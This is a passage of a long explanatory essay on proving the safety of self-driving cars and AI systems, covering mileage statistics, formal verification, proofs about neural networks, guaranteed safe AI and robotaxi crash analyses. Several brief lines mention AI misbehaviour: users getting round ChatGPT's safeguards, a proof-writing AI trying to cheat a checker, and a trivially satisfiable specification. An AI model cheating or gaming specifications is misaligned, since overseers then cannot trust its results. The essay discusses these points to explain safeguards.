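Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic. The calculations assume a known, fixed human rate, although police reports miss many crashes and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The calculations also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test.

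The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks. Waymo has driven 200 million driverless miles, so the smallest of the death-rate figures is now within a company's reach. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, so the result comes too late to inform the decision to deploy.

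### Getting by with fewer miles

Engineers have several ways to reach a conclusion sooner. Each substitutes an assumption for some of the test miles, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than that assumption.

The simplest way to reduce the testing needed is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, argues that a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. The argument depends on a driverless car's crashes being about as deadly as a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. A driverless car might have half as many crashes per mile, because it never gets distracted in slow traffic, but kill someone in one crash out of 50, because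 it sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at speed. It would look twice as safe by its crash count but cause about 74% more deaths per mile.

Simulation can add many miles to road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted in full, that would nearly have matched the 11 billion in the table. But they do so only if the simulator presents the same dangers as often as real roads do, and if the cars' sensors and other road users behave as they would in reality. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. Fast computers had made very long tests practical, they argued, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that marks each result as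 right or wrong.

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. With importance sampling, engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulation and give each crash a smaller weight, using the frequency correction described earlier for the runway detector. Suppose a car crashes in one drive out of a million, always after another vehicle cuts in sharply. Engineers would have to simulate 100 million ordinary drives to see 100 crashes. If they make sharp cut-ins 1,000 times as common and count each crash as a thousandth of one, they need only 100,000 drives for an equally precise estimate.

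In a real simulation, engineers don't know in advance which manoeuvres lead to crashes. In dense reinforcement learning, a method Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, the simulated traffic learns by trial and error to create dangerous situations. The training uses only the few moments when a crash is possible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same kind of learning to adapt the traffic to the vehicle being tested.

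The frequency correction still depends on knowing how common each situation is on real roads. If sharp cut-ins are five times as common as assumed, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. Running more simulated drives would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Accelerated testing in the older sense, feeding a system its inputs faster than normal, works best for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 days of testing could show that a program meets their one-in-a-billion target if it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs each second, so it has little idle time to skip, and neither does a car's driving software.

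### Starting with an opinion

The rule of three does not account for anything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge by stating how probable they think each possible failure rate is, then using the test results to update those probabilities. When a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on their initial probabilities, and few people can justify a precise probability for every possible rate.

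Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao and colleagues ask for one number, θ, the engineers' confidence before road testing that the car meets its design goal, for example a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p. They then choose whichever full set of probabilities fits that statement and makes the car look worst. In the worst case, the car either just meets its goal or is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. After n miles without a death,

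P(at least as safe as a human) = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

If the engineers were 90% confident at the start, they need 69 million clean miles to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they were 10% confident, they need 476 million, more than the 275 million required by the rule of three.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the engineers must already be 90% confident before the 69 million miles raise their confidence to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that there is seldom enough evidence for such strong prior beliefs. If people die during the test, the method can also require far more miles than the classical one. In one example with 43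 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

Some of the initial confidence could come from tests of the networks themselves. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide a classifier's possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each, and weight the results by how often each region occurs in use, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Engineers can then test many slight variations of a labelled image without labelling each one, but they have to assume that every input in a region has the same correct label and that they know how often each region occurs.

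Safety assessments also need detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that is meant to intervene when a car plans something dangerous. A log may record that the monitor made four mistakes but not whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. The paper shows that engineers who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

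A company can also collect the evidence after deployment, by starting with a few cars and adding more as they accumulate miles without a failure. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and consider it inevitable, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). Small steps help because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven a million miles without a failure has a 91% chance of driving another 100,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of driving another ten million. The people who share the road with the first cars bear the risk while the evidence is still limited.

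### When the software changes

All these calculations apply to a single version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires some road testing of every new version before anyone makes a claim about its failure rate. A company that updates its cars every month would replace each version before even a fleet of 10,000 cars had driven the 275 million miles.

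Throwing away the old evidence after each update would be wasteful, since most updates are probably improvements. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it survives. Suppose that a first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the assumptions above, and the company then releases a second version. The number of further clean miles depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse:

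| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the engineers are 80% confident that the second version is no worse than the first, it needs more than twice as many test miles as the first did. This is because they began the first test 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, and they have no such confidence in the second version. The remaining 20% allows for the possibility that the update made the car much more dangerous.

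The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the engineers are 80% sure that the roads there are no more dangerous than in the old one. An update to the driving software may matter less if a separate, unchanged safety system catches most of the software's mistakes. In that case, Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation, though they note that new software can make new kinds of mistakes that the safety system wasn't designed to catch.

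### Was Waymo getting better?

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, often because a human driver takes over. These records seem to offer a way to check whether companies' updates are improvements, as the companies would like to show. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports.

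Pan and colleagues reanalysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

expected number = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. Waymo's β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, which would add up to roughly 40% over two years.

Analysts test whether such a trend is real by comparing it with its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could move the estimate. The usual calculation assumes that disengagements occur independently, so monthly counts vary by a predictable amount. For Waymo's trend, this calculation gave a standard error of 0.011. Analysts generally want a trend to be about twice its standard error before they take it seriously, so the evidence was already weak.

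Waymo's counts also varied more than independent events would. Their variance was 2.03 times what the model predicted, perhaps because some months had unusual routes or a different mix of cars. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The 95% range for the trend then runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1% a month. Over two years, that ranges from a 70% improvement to a 30% deterioration.

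| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four and may well have been improving too, but these counts can't establish it.

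Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for accident counts because they depend on the safety driver. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one fails to take over when the car does something dangerous. A company can therefore lower its count by changing its instructions to drivers. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning further tests but that nobody should base a safety decision on it.

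## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

A road test covers only the situations that occur during it, while a mathematical proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions. Formal verification means proving that a model of a system meets its specification for every permitted input.

Suppose a program receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns a if a is larger and b otherwise. Its specification requires the result to be one of the two numbers and no smaller than either. On a modern computer, each number can have 2⁶⁴ values, so testing every pair at a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. A proof that the program meets its specification has two cases. If a is larger, the program returns a, which is larger than b. Otherwise, it returns b, which is at least as large as a.

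Real programs have far more cases, so engineers write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step.

### A kernel and a compiler

An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do what its specification requires. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

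Tests of compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, show what mathematical proof can achieve. Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to several C compilers and by 2011 had reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has been proved to preserve a program's meaning when translating it. The researchers found a few errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed those, the researchers used six years of processor time on further tests and found no more wrong translations.

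The proofs still depend on things outside them. For seL4, the original assumptions included these:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The C compiler translates the code correctly | A compiler bug changes what the kernel does (later work checked the machine code directly for some processors) |
| The start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written machine-level code are correct | The proof does not cover a mistake there |
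| The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe | Reading some memory cells very rapidly can change the contents of neighbouring cells |
| The specification includes everything users care about | It leaves out timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes |

The hardware assumption has failed in practice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

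### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it too. The property they most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than some limit ε alters the network's answer. For an image x,

label(x + c) = label(x), for every change c that moves each pixel value by at most ε

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. Nobody can test every image individually, but a verifier can sometimes check them all at once. A verifier is a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples.

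Verifiers exploit the way most networks are built. A typical unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can find its extreme values. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that avoids checking most of these combinations. The solver treats each unit's input and output as separate unknowns, lets their values be temporarily inconsistent, and then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it considers the "on" and "off" cases separately for only some units, and often for none.

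Katz and colleagues tried the solver on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 networks has 300 units, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and recommends a turn or reports that there is no conflict. Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write exact rules about them. For example, a network must not report "no conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

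Some of these checks originally took days, and some never finished. The ACAS Xu rules are now a standard test in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the network follows the rule in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47. Verification can therefore also find faults that tests might miss.

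The fastest verifiers work with bounds. Suppose that a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, but this only shows that y is at most 2. The bound is loose because the two terms can't both be positive, so the verifier splits the range of x in half. If x is positive, the second term is zero, and if x is negative, the first term is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof. Leading verifiers do the same with thousands of units, splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

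The winner of the 2026 competition obtained these results on some of the tests:

| Test | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (the VGG-16 network) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

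A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 checks allow only one pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, and two of the three classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no verifier proved them robust around any of the images in the test.

VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, which had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves certain properties of single layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, and proofs about one layer don't establish what the whole model will write.

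Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that correctly labels 57% of a standard set of small photographs. For 35% of the photographs, a verifier can also prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 3% of its range. The best networks without proofs are much more accurate, and they still label about 75% of photographs correctly when researchers alter the pixels to try to fool them. But that 75% covers only the attacks researchers have tried, while the 35% covers every possible attack of that size.

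Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some problems arise because many verifiers are designed as if the network's arithmetic were exact, while the hardware running the network rounds numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

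### No formula for a pedestrian

A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to an image and its near copies, but not that the label is right. If a network labels a child in fog as a bag, a verifier may be able to prove that it gives the same wrong label to every near copy of that image.

To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would first need a formula specifying which arrays of pixel values show one. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of the network. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to write as a formula, and that individual pixels, though precise, have no meaning that an engineer could refer to in a rule.

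Small pixel changes are a poor substitute for a definition, because a pedestrian who takes one step alters thousands of pixels by much more than ε and is still a pedestrian. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most research had concentrated on such small changes, and that it was unclear whether the methods would work for more complex ones, such as rotating an image. The 2026 competition includes a test in which the camera moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

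Another approach is to define the images through a second network, called a generator, that draws them. In one of the competition's tests, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a car at that distance. The network being tested estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate is nearly right for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. The proof then covers a meaningful set of pictures, but only those the generator can draw, so it doesn't apply to a car half hidden by a hedge if the generator never draws one.

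### Proofs about distances

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't specify it for the part that recognises objects. For example, the rule "Do not hit the car in front" concerns positions and speeds, which have exact definitions.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, takes this approach. Its best-known rule sets a minimum following distance. Suppose that the car in front, travelling at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_max. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a_max during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The gap must be at least the difference between their stopping distances:

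d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, no gap is needed. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, a_max is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

As long as the assumptions hold, a car that starts with at least this gap and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap shrinks to the limit cannot hit the car in front. Other rules cover changing lanes, giving way and driving where parked cars block the view. The rules are meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash, though another driver may still run into it.

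The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 119 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 135 metres. Someone has to choose which of these cases the rule will cover. Choosing the larger gap is more cautious, but other drivers will keep moving into it.

The formula also requires the true distance and speeds, which a driverless car has to estimate with neural networks. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and colleagues address this with a "perception contract", according to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. They first assume that the vehicle's controller is safe when it perceives its surroundings perfectly. They then work out how much error the perception system adds, and prove that the vehicle remains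 safe as long as the error stays within a certain bound. The article compares this to a speedometer that may be wrong by up to 5 mph. The driver can still avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

The same idea applies to the distance a car keeps from the one in front. Suppose the car's estimate of the gap is never wrong by more than 3 metres, and its estimate of the front car's speed is never wrong by more than 1 metre per second. If the front car seems to be travelling at 30 metres per second, it may be travelling at as little as 29, which raises the required gap to 83 metres. Adding 3 metres for the error in the gap gives 86. A car that keeps a measured gap of 86 metres is safe for every error within the bounds, and proving this doesn't require defining what a car looks like in pixels.

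Mitra describes the guarantee that the network stays within the bounds as statistical, so a smaller testing problem remains. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million independent images without a violation to show that the error exceeds the bound at most once in a million images. Those images must resemble the ones the vehicle will encounter. A network that fails to detect the car in front also violates the bounds, by far more than 3 metres.

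Mitra's team has used the method to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. When the article appeared, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental plane. These tasks suit the method because a runway or a lane is much easier to describe than everything that may cross a street.

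### Can the whole world go into the proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. They call their programme guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

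Advocates of mathematical proof mainly argue that tests can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Advocates also cite the safety record of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

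Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that software bugs would not make its landing computer fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk. Makers of driverless cars also use formal methods, but none sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

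Some of the proposed guarantees would need much more detailed models. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested machines that make DNA and provably cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need accurate data about the particular body. They would also have to show that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

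Defenders answer that Dickson criticises a stronger proposal than the one they defend. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human. A model also doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to a certain speed, and the verifier must then prove that the car is safe whichever way the pedestrian moves. More broadly, defenders argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

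This last reply is right, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the consequences. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that they have proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only about 96.5%. To guarantee no more than one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be about one in 36 trillion. Showing this from driving alone would take as long as testing the car directly, about 3 billion hours.

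The proof still has an advantage over the road test. When the company updates the car's software, it has to repeat the proof, but most of the evidence about braking distances and walking speeds remains valid. Engineers can also use measurements from elsewhere, such as a century of experiments on tyres. A world model based on well-understood physics may therefore justify much more trust than the car's own mileage could. People are harder to model. The car can hardly drive past a busy pavement if the verifier assumes that pedestrians may do anything physically possible, but if the verifier assumes that they usually behave sensibly, the proof no longer holds when one doesn't.

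Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both proposals, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than try to verify arbitrary systems, and should start with infrastructure such as cryptography and computer hardware. Another participant agreed that a programmer can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but doubted that anyone can prove it harmless to everything else. A series of innocent requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover every other system on the internet that the program might contact.

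By late 2026 nobody had produced a complete guarantee for an AI system in the open world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a vision of agents that learn a world model and build a simpler version of it for the verifier as they go. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't make a learned world model safe, since errors can also enter through its memory, planning or later updates. Zheng and colleagues consider complete verification in open environments infeasible for now. They recommend that engineers prove what they can about separate parts and combine those proofs with tests and runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates.

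### When machines write the proofs

The 20 person-years of work behind seL4 help to explain why engineers have verified so little software. In 2024 Omohundro reported a forecast that AI systems would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so proving is coming to need little human labour. They can also write the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, two researchers at Stony Brook University, built one in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 checks in the main track and gave no wrong answers. The winner settled 3,164.

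Engineers don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also describes a program that examined a small network that had learned to add, and rewrote what the network had learned as ordinary code. A verification tool then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in the training data. This is a toy example, and nobody has done the same for a network that recognises pedestrians.

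Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone choose the right specification. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The engineer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification for sorting needs only these two lines, but seL4's runs to thousands. AI can help by criticising a draft or finding cases where two drafts give different results, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but a person still has to decide which result is right.

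A proof also cannot establish that a model fits the world. For example, someone has to measure how much grip worn tyres have on a wet road, because reasoning alone cannot reveal it. Dickson therefore expects AI to help far more with proving than with modelling. Another critic takes a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supporting the use of AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

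### Where error-free behaviour is possible

Engineers can build a program that never gives a wrong answer if its inputs are complete and exact and a correct output can be defined precisely. Sorting, arithmetic, encryption and compiling meet these conditions. So do simple cases of translating a program from one programming language to another, where the new program must do the same as the old one. These are the tasks with a reliability ceiling of 1, which engineers can reach by proving the program correct. The hardware can still fail, but engineers can measure its failure rate and reduce it by the classical method of adding redundancy.

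A learned system can take part in such tasks without being reliable itself. Suppose a network proposes two factors of a large number, and a verified program multiplies them and releases the answer only if the product equals that number. Even if the network is wrong nine times out of ten, users will never get a wrong answer, though they will often get none. The same arrangement works for any task in which a program can check an answer exactly, including writing proofs.

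Some driving tasks are of this kind. A verified program can check that a planned path keeps the required distance from every object on the car's internal map, but not that the map includes every object on the road.

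## How is a self-driving car built so that a mistake does not become a crash?

No perception system can detect every object and identify each one correctly, so engineers place several safeguards between a perception error and a collision. Each safeguard is there in case the earlier ones fail, an arrangement called defence in depth.

A self-driving car's software may misidentify a person who is pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, far from any crossing, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe in 2018. To keep such a mistake from causing a crash, the car's makers can limit where and how fast it drives, fit several kinds of sensor, and make it cautious around objects it can't identify. They can also add an independent collision check and a backup computer, program the car to stop when it can't continue, and employ people to help it. Each of these safeguards has failed at least once on a public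 road or has a known weakness.

### Where and how fast the car may drive

Limiting the conditions in which the software may drive, known as its operational design domain, protects people before the car meets any object. According to the NTSB, Uber let its software drive in Tempe only on routes it had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on motorways, in heavy rain or in snow. The speed limit matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber's software would use, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 9 metres from 25 mph.

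A company that keeps its cars off motorways still can't control where pedestrians cross the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers had occasionally met people crossing between junctions. The software still did not allow for a pedestrian who intended to cross anywhere except near a crosswalk.

### Sensors that miss the same thing

Most robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, because each has different weaknesses. Cameras pick up colour and fine detail but need light. Lidar measures shapes in the dark, but fog scatters its beams. Radar works in fog and measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse.

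Suppose that two sensors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million cases. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, that blinds both at once. With q as the chance that one sensor misses and β as the shared fraction,

P(both miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

Both sensors now miss the same object about once in 20,000 objects, which is 50 times as often as the calculation that assumes independent failures predicts. Almost all of these shared misses come from the shared cause. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness in fog would hardly change the result, although the same calculation would predict one miss in a billion. Halving the misses that each sensor makes on its own would hardly change it either. To reduce the shared misses substantially, engineers have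 to find a sensor that works in fog or keep the car off the road when it is foggy.

A shared cause such as fog can affect several sensors at once, but shared causes also affect things that people have deliberately kept apart. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At the time, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

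Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about one input in 1,400. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of the same inputs. If these two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

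The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard, not because they had copied each other. For example, several had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They remembered that the angle between the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

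Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusion covered only one small program, and it was that several versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Many pairs of programs in the experiment never failed together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that small differences in how the programmers worked would probably do little to reduce the shared failures. The question has become practical again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports.

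For a self-driving car, the hard cases are scenes that few training sets contain. Two networks may both fail on such a scene, even if they have different designs and use different sensors.

Extra sensors help only if the software uses what they detect. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus. The lidar had located the bus correctly, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. But the software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the back would be, and rejected the lidar's measurement because it didn't match the prediction.

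### Planning around an unidentified object

In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked. The Uber car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, more than three times the car's braking distance. The NTSB's timeline shows how the software handled the measurements.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
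| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately driving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

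Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it never detected that one object had been moving steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds. It also had an unsafe default of treating any object it couldn't identify as stationary.

A cautious planner keeps the record of an object's movement however the object is labelled, as Uber's software did after the crash. It can also treat everything solid as a possible person. Cruise's software had such a rule, which worked, though late, in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The software had mostly stopped tracking the woman after the first collision,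 but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person. It gave the braking command a quarter of a second before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

The robotaxi could have acted earlier. It sped up while the woman was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Her predicted path and the other car's crossed almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. Even when she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, braking immediately would have avoided contact.

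Some of Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. They have a point, since few people would think to test this particular sequence. But a driver who sees a person stranded in the next lane with a car heading towards her has reason to slow down, even without predicting exactly what will follow. The investigators noted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

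### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

If the planner still chooses a dangerous path, a separate mechanism can overrule it. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this, called the Simplex architecture. The system normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe. It also has a backup controller that does little except keep the system out of danger, and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A runtime monitor switches control to the backup before the complex controller can lead the system into a situation the backup couldn't recover from.

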